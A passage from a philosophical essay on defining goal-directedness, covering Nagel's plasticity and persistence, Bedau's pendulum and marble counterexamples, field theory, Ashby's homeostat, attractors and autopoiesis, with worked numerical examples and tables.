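Nagel added a variable for the environment, so that the initial change could also come from there. He required the variables to be independent of one another, partly to exclude pendulums. His definition is easiest to apply to goals of maintenance, since S begins in G. A falcon chasing a starling has not caught it yet, so the definition must also cover systems that are on course for G. *Teleology* therefore describes S as being in G or tending toward it. But "tending toward G" still needs explaining. Braithwaite's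 definition may explain it, if the phrase means that the falcon's behavior would end in a catch under some range of conditions.

*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) places Nagel among those who define goal-directedness by mechanism, whereas *Teleology* emphasizes that his definition leaves out the precise mechanism. These descriptions are compatible because Nagel requires parts that respond to one another but doesn't specify whether they do so through nerves, hormones or levers.

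### Water in the blood

In Nagel's simplified account of how the blood keeps its proportion of water steady, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When drinking raises the proportion or sweating lowers it, the kidneys and muscles change the rates at which they remove and release water.

In this invented example of how the definition applies, the blood totals 100 units, 90 of them water, and G is the state in which water makes up between 89 and 91 percent of the blood. A is the water gained by drinking minus the water lost by sweating, B is the water the kidneys remove, and C is the water the muscles release, all during the same hour.

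| Situation | A | B | C | Water at the end | Water if B and C had stayed at ordinary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hour | +3 | 4 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| A long drink | +20 | 20 | 0 | 90% | 91.5% |
| Hard exercise | −10 | 1 | 11 | 90% | 88.5% |
| Extreme heat with nothing to drink | −30 | 1 | 15 | 88.1% | 85.1% |

After the long drink, the kidneys remove 20 units of water and the muscles release none, which exactly cancels the gain. The drink alone would have taken the blood out of G, and so would the response of the kidneys and muscles alone, by lowering the blood to about 88 percent water. Nagel's third condition requires that the disturbance and the response keep the system in G only in combination.

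In extreme heat, the kidneys can't remove much less water, and the muscles have reached their limit. Their response still reduces the loss, but not enough to keep the blood in G. The system is therefore directively organized over a range that includes the drink and the exercise but not this heat.

"Exactly one pair" has to mean that a body organized in this way produces one particular pair for each disturbance. It can't mean that only one pair would keep the blood in G, because after the long drink the kidneys could have removed 21 units and the muscles released 1, with the same result.

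G has to be a band rather than an exact value because, as Bedau explains, the concentration of water in the blood itself controls the kidneys and muscles. As with the thermostat, small deviations trigger the changes that prevent larger ones.

### Two marks or one

By 1977 Nagel was summing up this pattern as plasticity and persistence. A system's behavior is plastic with respect to G if the system can reach G from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to changes that would otherwise prevent G. The regulation of blood concentration is plastic because the concentration returns to its usual level whether it starts too high or too low, and persistent because the kidneys and muscles compensate for changes.

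Nagel appealed to persistence in arguing against Mayr's view that goal-directed processes are those controlled by a program. According to Suppes, Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by a program but is not persistent. If someone holds the leg still after tapping the knee, the body makes no other movement to raise the foot.

The snake's strike is harder to classify. The snake can hit a frog from many starting positions, so its behavior is plastic, but it lacks persistence during the strike because it can't compensate if the frog jumps. If the description begins earlier, while the snake is still taking aim, a jump before the strike is a disturbance for which it can compensate. How we classify a starling's swerve during the falcon's chase also depends on when the description begins. The swerve is a disturbance if the description includes it, but if the description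 begins afterward, the swerve has only given the falcon a different starting position.

This suggests that persistence is closely related to plasticity at every stage of the behavior. If a system would reach G from any state in some set, and a disturbance moves it from one of those states to another, it will still reach G unless further disturbances keep interrupting it. (Mathematicians call G an attractor and the set its basin.) The snake does not fit this description, because halfway through a strike it would miss a frog that had moved.

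Plasticity without persistence is weak evidence of goal-directedness. Lee and McShea point out that something wandering at random on a line or an unbounded plane will eventually reach any given place from any starting point. Given unlimited time and no obstacles, a bacterium drifting at random would therefore pass Nagel's test for plasticity with respect to every crumb in its surroundings.

For this reason, Lee and McShea use both words differently. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance something is to move toward its goal after a perturbation. Something wandering at random along a line moves toward the goal half the time, so only a probability above one half counts. They measure plasticity by how much a greater starting distance lengthens the path, compared with the path of something that heads straight for the goal. They applied these measures to bacteria moving up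 a chemical gradient and to a person following a gradient of heat, and found that persistence and plasticity seem to be partly independent. Their results bear on how strongly goal-directed a system is, once someone has identified its goal. They acknowledge that the results do not test whether a system has a goal.

Persistence has yet another meaning in the random-walk literature, where something is persistent if it keeps moving in the same direction. A bacterium that swims in a straight line away from its food is highly persistent in that sense, but not at all in Lee and McShea's.

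### Whether the goal words are gone

Sommerhoff's definition refers to events, times, possible values and causes, Braithwaite's to initial states, field conditions and the last event in a chain, and Nagel's to parts, ranges and changes. The letter G in these definitions only marks a state or an outcome. People may call it the goal when they explain the definitions, but replacing "goal" with "G-state" throughout would leave the definitions intact.

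Words such as "disturbance" and "compensate" seem more likely to presuppose a goal, since people usually speak of disturbing something that is trying to do something else. Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensatory changes. This could become circular if compensatory changes were then defined as responses to disturbances. Nagel's three lines avoid this. A change is a disturbance with respect to G if G would not hold when only that change occurred. A further change compensates for it if G holds when both occur. Neither definition requires knowing the system's goal, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues defined feedback by reference to a goal.

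The choice of G could still presuppose a goal. Wallenmaier complains that neither Sommerhoff nor Nagel restricts what G can be. *Teleology* reads Nagel as requiring G to be distinctive of the system and not accidental to it. If "distinctive" means that this system maintains G and most others do not, the requirement does not presuppose a goal. If it means that G is the state the system is supposed to be in, the definition relies on the idea of a goal, which it was meant to explain. The first reading seems preferable, although it allows a great many states to count as G.

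### Ranges and degrees

Each definition depends on a range of conditions: the set of possible values of C for Sommerhoff, the variancy for Braithwaite and K_A for Nagel. Calling the regulation of blood water goal-directed without mentioning a range is therefore incomplete, like calling a rope strong without saying how much it can hold.

Every regulator fails if the disturbance is large enough, and a range of one value is too small to show any compensation. According to *Teleology*, any minimum number of disturbances between these extremes would be arbitrary, and Braithwaite and Nagel instead treated plasticity and persistence as matters of degree. Nagel suggested that a measure of K_A would give a "degree of directive organization", but he did not explain how to measure the range, which is also the problem with the size of a variancy.

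Wallenmaier tried to supply such a measure. He objected that a yes-or-no definition puts a system that can deal with two disturbances in the same class as one that can deal with 25. He proposed measuring the variety of disturbances in bits, as information theory does, so eight equally likely temperatures amount to three bits. A regulator's efficiency is the fraction of this variety that it keeps from reaching the regulated quantity. He multiplied this efficiency by the variety that reaches the controller, so a perfect regulator facing six bits scores twice as high as one facing three.

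The number of bits depends on how likely each disturbance is. If someone moves from a place with variable weather to one with steady weather, their temperature regulation gets a lower score, even though their body can do everything it could before. So the measure is better suited to describing how much regulating a system does in its surroundings than how the system is organized.

Wallenmaier also objected that Sommerhoff and Nagel require success for every value in the range, while living things are less reliable. A hormone released into the blood will probably reach its target, but it may not. Requiring only a high probability of success could answer this objection and make the theory more realistic, but it would add another quantity that comes in degrees.

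### Cases that never arise

The definitions also depend on what would happen in circumstances that may never occur. Sommerhoff's set contains several possible speeds, though the aircraft has only one when it is over the lighthouse. A variancy can include weather that never occurs. Nagel's second condition concerns what would happen if A changed and B and C did not, but in a working system B and C change too.

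Counterfactuals were in the system-property theory from the start, though Tugby presents them as the obvious way to repair it when systems fail to reach their goals. He defines plasticity as achieving an outcome from different starting positions or by alternative paths. Taken literally, this would require several successes, so a falcon that hunted only once could not have plastic behavior. A gun that only ever fires one shot can still satisfy Sommerhoff's definition, because the other speeds need only be possible. The shot must hit the aircraft, since the actual pair must also lead to G, so a gun whose only shell is a dud does not qualify.

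As with the thermostat, the way each system works now makes these counterfactuals true, and we can explain them without mentioning a goal. The gun would have aimed at 480 m if the aircraft had been flying at 80 m/s, because its machinery multiplies the measured speed by six. The counterfactuals about the blood are true because of how the kidneys and muscles respond to its concentration of water.

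## Why pendulums and marbles in bowls seem to qualify

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the sides, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back. Its behavior is therefore plastic and persistent with respect to resting at the bottom, yet hardly anyone would say that getting there is its goal. A pendulum swinging to rest raises the same difficulty, and so does an elastic solid that springs back into shape, an example from Garson's *Function and Teleology* (2008). Bedau calls the task of excluding such systems the equilibrium problem.

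The problem is widespread. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent. The theory can't exclude all equilibrium systems, because it would then exclude the regulation of water in the blood. It needs a further condition that separates this regulation from the marble's behavior without mentioning goals.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, required the variables that govern the system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. A simple pendulum seems to fail this test. If its bob has mass m and hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the force along its arc is:

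restoring force = −m × g × sin θ

When a given pendulum is 10 degrees from vertical, the restoring force on it can have only one value. By contrast, no law of physics prevents the kidneys from removing a lot of water from the blood while the muscles release a lot into it.

Okasha finds the requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau complains that it is unclear which variables must be independent. He rejects six conditions that a defender of the theory might adopt. In the table, a restoring force moves the system back toward its supposed goal and a disturbing force moves it away.

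| What the condition requires | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | A pendulum on a rubber band or under a balloon has them, but has no goal |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet has them, but has no goal |
| At least two independent restoring forces that are coordinated | The kidneys and muscles regulate the blood without being coordinated |
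| Restoring forces that are independent of disturbing forces | In most real regulators, the response depends on the disturbance |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl meets this condition |
| No simple and direct causal link between disturbing and restoring forces | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum meets this condition |

The rubber band changes length with the local temperature, and gravity on the bob under the balloon weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Most real pendulums also depend on more than one independent variable, because things like air resistance vary, so the counterexample succeeds. But the temperature does not help bring the bob back, so a natural revision is to require two independent restoring forces instead.

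The steel pendulum has two forces that pull the bob back, gravity and the magnet's attraction. They are as independent in Nagel's sense as the kidneys and muscles are. Each force has only one possible value when the bob is at 10 degrees, but working kidneys and muscles also have only one rate each at a given concentration of water in the blood. To call the organs independent, we have to imagine changing one without the other, perhaps with a drug that affects only the kidneys. We can equally well imagine a stronger magnet, so this counterexample succeeds too. The condition also excludes too much, because it rules out thermostats that control only one heater.

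Bedau's argument about coordination is weaker. He says the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. That is true of Nagel's simplified account. In a real body, the brain detects the concentration of the blood, releases a hormone that acts on the kidneys, and makes the person thirsty. This looks a lot like coordination. Still, if a thermostat with one heater has a goal, coordination can't be necessary for having a goal.

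Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones fails more badly, because a regulator works by making its response depend on the disturbance. Sommerhoff had built that dependence into his definition. After criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about.

### The governor and the shattered bowl

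Nagel illustrated this exception with the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. Nagel pointed out that if the governor isn't connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The speed and the spread depend on each other only because of how someone has connected the governor to the engine.

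Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how the system is put together. If the bowl is shattered or its sides are cut off, the marble no longer rolls back, and the disturbing and restoring forces become independent. The intact bowl therefore meets the condition, just as the governor does.

This counterexample is less convincing than it looks. The arms of an unhitched governor can still spread by different amounts, whatever the speed of the engine. A marble on a flat table has no restoring force, so although its position can vary, there is no second variable for it to be independent of.

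Bedau was right that the condition fails, but he needed a different example, such as a marble on a spring. If a spring joins a marble to one end of a straight, level groove, the marble returns to about the same place after a push. Someone who unhooks the spring can stretch or compress it by any amount, wherever the marble is. This marble passes Nagel's test as well as the governor does, but it has no more of a goal than the marble in the bowl.

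The philosopher Robert Van Gulick proposed excluding simple and direct causal links. In reply, Bedau describes an absurd pendulum that surely has no goal. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet powered by a generator at a distant waterfall, and the length of the band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

But most of this complexity plays no part in correcting disturbances. The traffic changes the length of the pendulum whether or not anything has disturbed the bob, and when something does, the magnet pulls it back directly. One could make the link between disturbance and correction indirect by adding a sensor that detects the bob's position and a motor that moves it back, but it is much less obvious that such a machine has no goal. The condition also excludes too much. It would rule out a toilet tank, because the float closes the valve through a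 single arm.

### A separate supply of energy

Garson suggests that it may be hard to exclude the marble without requiring goal-directed systems to have a specific mechanism, such as negative feedback. But even a falling raindrop has feedback in a broad sense. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that a pendulum and a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open also have stabilizing feedback loops. As the water in the bathtub rises, it presses harder on the drain and flows out faster, until outflow equals inflow.

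William Powers, who developed a theory of behavior based on control engineering, drew a narrower distinction. In *Perceptual Control Theory at 40* (1994), he imagines an adult leveling a seesaw that holds a heavy child and a light child by pressing down on the light child's end. The adult sees the board's angle by a little reflected light, which exerts no measurable force on the board. The force of the push comes from energy stored in the adult's body. The influence therefore runs one way through the adult, from the angle to the push, whereas in an ordinary physical link the thing pushed pushes back equally hard. The adult can also decide to hold the board at a different angle.

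A marble in a bowl has no separate energy supply for returning to the bottom. Lifting a 5-gram marble 2 centimeters up the side takes about a thousandth of a joule, and the marble returns using only the energy it gained from that disturbance. By contrast, when the weather turns colder, a thermostat makes the heating supply more heat, and the extra heat comes from fuel.

The governor only partly fits Powers's description. Weinberger notes that the angle of its arms both registers the engine's speed and adjusts the valve, so it has no separate sensor. Its sensing also affects the engine slightly, because the engine has to do a little work to lift the balls. But the energy that speeds up a slow engine comes from the boiler, and the governor only controls how much steam gets through. The governor therefore differs from the bowl because it controls a supply of energy, not because it has a separate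 channel for sensing.

This suggests combining Powers's point about energy with what was right in Nagel's point about unhitching. The combined test has two parts:

- A disturbance, or the deviation that it causes, changes how much the system draws from a supply that the disturbance did not provide.
- It does so through a part that one could disconnect, so that the part and the regulated quantity could then vary separately.

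| System | Changes how much it draws from a supply? | Through a part one could disconnect? |
|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | No |
| Marble on a spring | No | Yes |
| Bathtub with the tap running | No | No |
| The Sun's core | Yes | No |
| Steam engine with a governor | Yes | Yes |
| Toilet tank | Yes | Yes |

If someone scoops a bucketful of water out of the bathtub, the tap will replace it, but the tap runs at the same rate throughout. In the toilet tank, the water level determines how far the valve opens. The Sun shows why the second part of the test matters. If fusion in its core speeds up, the core expands and cools, which slows fusion down again. A disturbance therefore changes how fast the Sun uses its fuel, but the Sun has no valve or governor that one could disconnect.

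The combined test also excludes Bedau's pendulums, including the absurd one, in which a generator powers a magnet. Moving the bob aside does not make that system draw on the generator in a way that brings the bob back.

Some odd cases still pass, such as the natural nuclear reactors that ran in uranium ore at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, about two billion years ago. Fission needed groundwater to slow the neutrons down. When the ore grew too hot, the water boiled away and fission died down until water returned. The water controlled the release of stored energy, and the amount of water and the ore's temperature could have varied separately if something had kept the water away from the ore. One could accept that Oklo regulated its temperature in the same sense as a crude thermostat does. That seems a little strange, though far less so than giving every marble a goal. Anyone who rejects it will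 probably have to look beyond how the system works, either to its history or, as Bedau does, to whether its behavior has any value.

Passing the test does not settle what the goal is, either. Weinberger stresses that an engine with a governor runs more slowly under a heavier load, much as the room with the feedback thermostat settles at a lower temperature in colder weather. Weinberger gives a standard equation for this kind of control:

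steam supplied = k × (desired speed − actual speed) + b

Here k is the strength of the response and b is a fixed amount. If k is 1, a desired speed of 100 with b at 10 gives the same behavior as a desired speed of 110 with b at 0. So the governor's behavior doesn't determine which speed it is supposed to be aiming at. Weinberger thinks that controllers that also add up their past errors have a set point in a stronger sense, since they have to keep track of how far they have strayed from it.

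### Letting the marble in

One could also accept that the marble is goal-directed. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, argues that falling rocks look like false cases of goal-directedness only because we understand gravity so well. Aristotle didn't have Newton's laws, and he thought that explaining why rocks fall required a purpose. Nagel conceded that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. Babcock then imagines that scientists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes find food. The microbes would become less mysterious, but they would behave just as before, so it would be odd to conclude that they had never been goal-directed.

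This is a good argument against making goals depend on which laws we know. But it doesn't show that the marble has a goal, because whether a system draws on a supply of energy or only gives back the energy of a push doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

Babcock's argument belongs to a wider theory that the biologist Daniel McShea first proposed. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) argue that a goal-directed thing takes its direction from a larger physical structure that surrounds it, which they call a field. A field can be a chemical gradient, the light from a bulb or the ecology of an island. By contrast, they argue, "lateral" direction between things of similar size, as when one billiard ball hits another, does not produce persistence or plasticity. They treat persistence and plasticity as typical signs of having a goal and ask what makes them possible, but they do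 not offer necessary and sufficient conditions for having one.

Dung beetles are one of Babcock and McShea's examples from life. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball, and it keeps going in a straight line over stones and through grass. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) reports experiments in which beetles wore small shields that blocked their view of the sky and could no longer find their way from the pile. According to field theory, the polarized light overhead directs the beetle, and its internal machinery only uses that direction.

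Their example from non-living nature is a rock falling down a well. The Earth's gravitational field directs the rock toward the bottom, so they count it as goal-directed, but only minimally. Babcock ranks a ball in a bowl slightly higher, because the ball can roll away from the bottom and come back, and ranks food-seeking bacteria higher still. In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, McShea (2016) explains the middle of this scale by saying that goal-directed behavior arises when something is partly free to wander and partly directed by a field.

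Persistence and plasticity alone do not rank the bacterium above the marble. A marble in a bowl of honey sinks back to the bottom every time, by a fairly direct route, while a bacterium often turns the wrong way. So the marble should score higher on Lee and McShea's measures, unless freedom to stray counts in the bacterium's favor, as it does for Babcock. Counting it that way may be reasonable, but it needs a separate argument.

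The field probably doesn't supply the whole direction either, since the same light can guide both a machine that seeks light and one that avoids it. The beetle uses the sky to hold a heading, apparently by storing what researchers call "celestial snapshots", but the sky does not show it where the dung pile is. A pebble under the same sky stays where it is. Babcock and McShea accept that to tell whether something in a field will be goal-directed, one has to look at its internal mechanisms as well as the field. The shields show that the beetle needs the light, but not that the light sets its goal.

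The theory may also count too many things as goal-directed. McShea (2023) accepts that most evolutionary trends would qualify to some degree. Babcock and McShea also discuss a swimmer who is carried out to sea by a current while struggling toward the beach. They say that this movement is goal-directed, but that the swimmer is not acting as an agent. Most people would say that the swimmer's goal is the beach. Calling the open sea a goal seems to confuse where something is going with what it is trying to do.

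Bedau's objections to counting nearly everything as goal-directed vary in strength. He quotes Nagel's worry that a word that applies to nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree partly answers this, since it is useful to say which objects are hot even though every object has some temperature. Bedau also objects that a defective regulator would have the wrong goal, because it would be plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. That is a real difficulty, but a theory that excluded marbles would still face it, because a thermostat that reads five degrees too low also keeps a room at the wrong temperature.

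Field theory still distinguishes the rock from the bacterium, but it calls the difference agency. For Babcock and McShea, an agent has fields inside it that direct its own parts. The bacterium controls the flagellum that propels it, while the rock controls no part of itself. People who deny that the rock has a goal may have had much the same difference in mind, so part of the disagreement is about whether "goal-directedness" should mean being directed by a field or controlling one's own parts.

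## Systems that adapt, organize themselves and maintain themselves

Hans Jonas argued in the early 1950s that a feedback machine such as a homing torpedo serves a purpose but has none of its own, even though it steers itself. If a human pilot inside a torpedo steers it into a ship, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is an instrument. A sensor and a motor that replace the pilot are as mechanical as the rest of the torpedo, so Jonas saw no reason to credit either these parts or the whole torpedo with a purpose.

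This argument is incomplete, because a whole can do things that none of its parts can do. No single part of a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature. But Jonas also argued that animals act because they need things. An animal doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it has to keep replacing its matter or it will die. Jonas called this "needful freedom". A torpedo needs nothing, so it has nothing at stake when it misses its target.

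A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock when its battery runs low, but it doesn't need to do this to survive. If it gets stuck under a sofa and its battery runs out, it stays undamaged until someone charges it, whereas feeding a mouse that has starved to death won't revive it.

Jonas also believed that we recognize need in other living things only because we are alive ourselves, so a purely physical description would always leave need out. Several theorists have tried to describe need in purely physical terms anyway.

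### A loop that changes another loop

At about the same time, Ashby (1952) tried to explain in *Design for a Brain* how behavior comes to suit an animal's needs. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, or crouch and stalk it. The grown cat sits where it is comfortably warm and moves closer when the fire burns low. Ashby assumed that an animal's physical and chemical state at each moment determines what it does then. He refused to explain any action by the advantage it would later bring, because he thought doing so would be circular when the aim was to explain why behavior looks purposeful.

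Ashby based his definition of adaptive behavior on survival. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one makes little difference to him, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimeters of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Ashby called variables like blood pressure essential variables. They are closely tied to survival and to one another, so a large change in one sooner or later brings large changes in the rest. An observer can find them by disturbing an animal in various ways and seeing which changes fade and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different. Behavior is adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits, which for glucose in the blood are about 0.06 and 0.18 percent.

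Ordinary negative feedback can keep a variable within limits if it is connected correctly. An autopilot connected to an aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round will increase a slight roll until the aircraft crashes. Ashby's remedy was to add a second loop. The first loop acts on the surroundings, and the second changes the first loop's settings whenever an essential variable passes a critical value. He called a system with both loops "ultrastable".

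The heated room can illustrate this. Suppose a unit that can either heat or cool the room supplies g(20 − T) units of heat, with g set to 9. With k = 1 and 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, as before. Someone then reverses the connection, so that the unit cools the room when it is below 20 °C. A second device checks the room every few hours. If the room is below 16 °C or above 24 °C, the device picks a new g at random from 9, 3, −3 and −9. With the connection reversed, 9 and 3 both make the cold room colder, and −3 only brings it to 15 °C, so the device will replace any of these. If it picks −9, the two reversals cancel out, the room returns to 18 °C, and the device stops picking. It has repaired the fault without any information about what it was.

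In his lecture slides on such systems, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes two kinds of disturbance: frequent small pushes to the main variables, and occasional lasting changes to the conditions under which the system works. The first loop deals with small pushes, such as the draft from the door, but only the second can deal with a lasting change, such as the reversed connection.

### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test his reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its own magnet had turned from the center, and the currents it received turned its magnet, so every movement changed the currents that caused the next ones. Depending on the settings, the magnets either returned to the center after a push or swung away faster and faster.

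Each unit also had a rotary switch with 25 positions, which could control the strength and direction of an incoming current's effect. Ashby took their values from a table of random numbers. Four switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet turned about 45 degrees from the center, a relay closed, and that unit's switch began stepping through its positions until the magnet came back.

In one test, Ashby used a single unit that fed its output back to itself, and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three unstable settings before it reached a stable one. In another test, he joined two of the magnets with a glass fiber, which he had not thought of doing until after he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches moved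 until they reached a combination that was stable with the fiber in place. When he removed the fiber, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings suited the joined magnets but not the separate ones.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* suggests interpreting the essential values as the machine's goal. The angle at which the relay closes fixes this goal, and that angle is part of how the machine is built now. The switch starts because a magnet has already turned too far, and stops because the magnet has come back. A good setting lasts because nothing moves the switch off it, even if someone is about to unplug the machine. So the explanation doesn't depend on future states. It still involves counterfactuals, since the machine counts as ultrastable partly because of what its switches would do if someone reversed a different connection.

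The homeostat fails as an answer to Jonas because its variables don't pass Ashby's own test for essential variables. If someone pushes a magnet past 45 degrees, the switch steps and the magnet returns, but the machine does not turn into anything else. The magnets' angles only stand in for essential variables because Ashby put the relays there, whereas survival sets the limits in an animal. Ashby noted that an animal's critical values must lie well inside the fatal ones, or it would die before its behavior changed.

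Ashby also applied the idea to *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. The biologist Herbert Jennings sent a cloud of carmine particles toward one. It took some in, then bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current of water that its hairs produce, then contracted into its tube, and at last broke loose and swam away. Each reaction replaced one that had not stopped the irritation, much as the homeostat's switch steps past unstable settings. But Ashby defined trial and error as a series in which each trial differs from the last but has no other special relation to it. *Stentor* usually tries its mild reactions before its drastic ones, which looks more like an inherited sequence than a random search and probably takes the animal less effort.

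Random search can also be extremely slow. If a system has 20 parts with two settings each, and only one combination works, it needs about a million tries on average. If each part can find its own setting separately, two tries per part are enough on average. Di Paolo describes "multistable" systems, made up of several ultrastable ones, which could avoid much of the delay if their parts don't interfere with one another too much.

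### Goals as attractors

Ashby set the homeostat's limits by where he put the relays. Another approach is to define the goal as whatever state the system itself tends toward. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines an attractor as a region of a system's possible states that the system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller such region. A pendulum hanging at rest is in an attractor. Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, identifies a goal with an attractor that is far from equilibrium, meaning that a flow of energy or matter keeps the system from running down. Pendulums and marbles in bowls don't have goals in this sense, because they come to rest when their energy is gone.

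Consider a tank in which a chemical speeds up its own production. Raw material flows in, and an outflow carries some of the chemical away. Let x be the amount of the chemical in the tank, and suppose that in each hour:

amount produced = 5x² / (4 + x²)

amount lost = x

| Amount now (x) | Produced per hour | Lost per hour | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | It stays at 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.5 | It falls toward 0 |
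| 1 | 1 | 1 | It balances, but any small push moves it away |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | It rises toward 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | It stays at 4 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 6 | It falls toward 4 |

There are two attractors, 0 and 4, and the boundary between their basins is at 1. If someone removes half of the chemical when there are 4 units, the remaining 2 will build up to 4 again, but if they remove 80 percent, the remaining 0.8 will dwindle away. The system compensates for a loss as long as the amount left is still in the basin of 4. It does this without a set point, and nothing in the tank measures x or compares it with 4. On Heylighen's account, 4 is the natural candidate for a goal, because the chemical lasts there only while production replaces what the outflow removes.

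The present rates of production and loss determine this goal. What happens next depends on the current amount of the chemical, so future states have no effect. But calling 4 units an attractor also implies what would happen if the tank held 2 units or 6, even if it never does. The account therefore appeals to unactualized states only in the way that calling something fragile does.

The main weakness of treating goals as attractors is that attractors move when conditions change. If the outflow speeds up so that the tank loses 1.2x an hour, the upper attractor drops from 4 to about 2.7. Above 1.25x it disappears, and the chemical always dies out. If goals are attractors, we have to say that the tank has a new goal, not that it still has the goal of 4 and is failing to reach it. This is awkward for the thermostat, because its attractor shifts with the weather even when nobody touches the dial.

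Principia Cybernetica Web uses a looser definition, in which a goal can be a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40 °C. This definition handles small shifts well. But the dynamics alone don't determine which states are acceptable, so that has to be explained by something else, such as what the body can survive.

Many systems are also far from equilibrium. The bathtub with the tap running keeps a steady water level only while water flows through it, so Heylighen's account seems to imply that bathtubs have goals unless it requires something more. One likely further requirement is that the system produce its own components. Heylighen argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex reaction networks, and that the results are self-maintaining "organizations".

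### Networks of reactions

Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, try to show step by step how this might happen. Theories of the origin of life often begin with autocatalytic sets, in which molecules speed up one another's formation. Busseniers and colleagues consider these sets too unstable and too dependent on their environment. They use Chemical Organization Theory, a mathematical method for finding sets of substances that can keep themselves going. In that theory a set of substances is an organization if it meets two conditions:

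1. Reactions among its members produce nothing outside the set.
2. The reactions can run at rates at which no member disappears faster than it forms.

For example, suppose that a food substance f flows in, a turns f into b, b turns f into a, and a and b slowly drain away. The set containing f, a and b is an organization. If one unit each of a and b drains away every hour and two units of f flow in, the set can replace what it loses by turning the f into one unit of each. The set containing only f and a is not an organization, because a would produce b. The set containing only f is also an organization, although no reactions take place in it.

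This method has an advantage over Nagel's definition, which begins with a system S whose parts someone has already identified. *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* starts from all the substances and reactions in a network, without assuming that any of them belong together, and treats the organizations that emerge as systems. On this approach, anything that counts as a system already has a basic sort of goal.

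The second condition, however, requires only that suitable rates be possible, even if the reactions never have them. If a makes half a unit of b an hour while a whole unit drains away, b will decline even though the set is an organization. The condition is therefore useful for finding sets that might last, but whether a set does last depends on its real rates, and whether it recovers from a disturbance depends on how those rates respond. Busseniers and colleagues add definitions of perturbation, action and goal, and combine them with the cybernetic ideas of reference levels and negative feedback.

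Researchers at CLEA, the same center in Brussels, hope for a more general result. *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* says that a successful model would suggest that goal-directedness tends to arise from any sufficiently rich set of interactions, whether chemical, social or of some other kind. That conclusion seems premature, because it is much easier to show that a network could maintain itself than to show that such networks are common.

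### Cells that produce themselves

In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, for the organization of living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that forms a distinct unit and produces the components the processes depend on. Their minimal example was a cell, which makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

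Maturana and Varela said that living systems have no purposes, as García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology*. They held that purposes belong to an observer's description of the system, so a cell does not have the goal of continuing to produce itself. Varela later changed his mind under Jonas's influence. In a paper published in 2002, after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber argued that living things do have purposes of their own. The facts about cells were the same for both views, so autopoiesis alone can't settle which is right.

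Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis alone cannot account for a cell being in danger and responding to it, because a cell either still produces itself or does not. He proposed adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to respond to whether it is approaching or moving away from the limits within which it can survive. According to García-Valdecasas, Di Paolo wanted to define adaptivity in purely descriptive terms, without using the idea of purpose.

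Suppose a cell dies if its store of some nutrient falls below 1 unit. One cell has 1.6 units and is losing 0.3 an hour, so it has two hours to live if nothing changes. Another has 1.6 units and is gaining 0.3 an hour. An adaptive cell would respond differently in the two situations, for instance by moving in the first and staying put in the second. Ashby's second loop does not distinguish the two situations, because neither cell has crossed a critical value.

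A cell can respond to approaching a limit by using only the present level of the relevant quantity and its present rate of change, so "approaching" need not refer to the future. *E. coli* does something like this when it compares the concentration of certain nutrients around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often if the concentration is rising. On Di Paolo's account, the cell's goal is to stay within the limits of survival, which are set by the conditions its self-production depends on. Its response depends on the present and the very recent past. If the response succeeds, the state in which the bacterium runs out of food two hours later remains unactualized, and it has no influence on anything.

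### Closure of constraints

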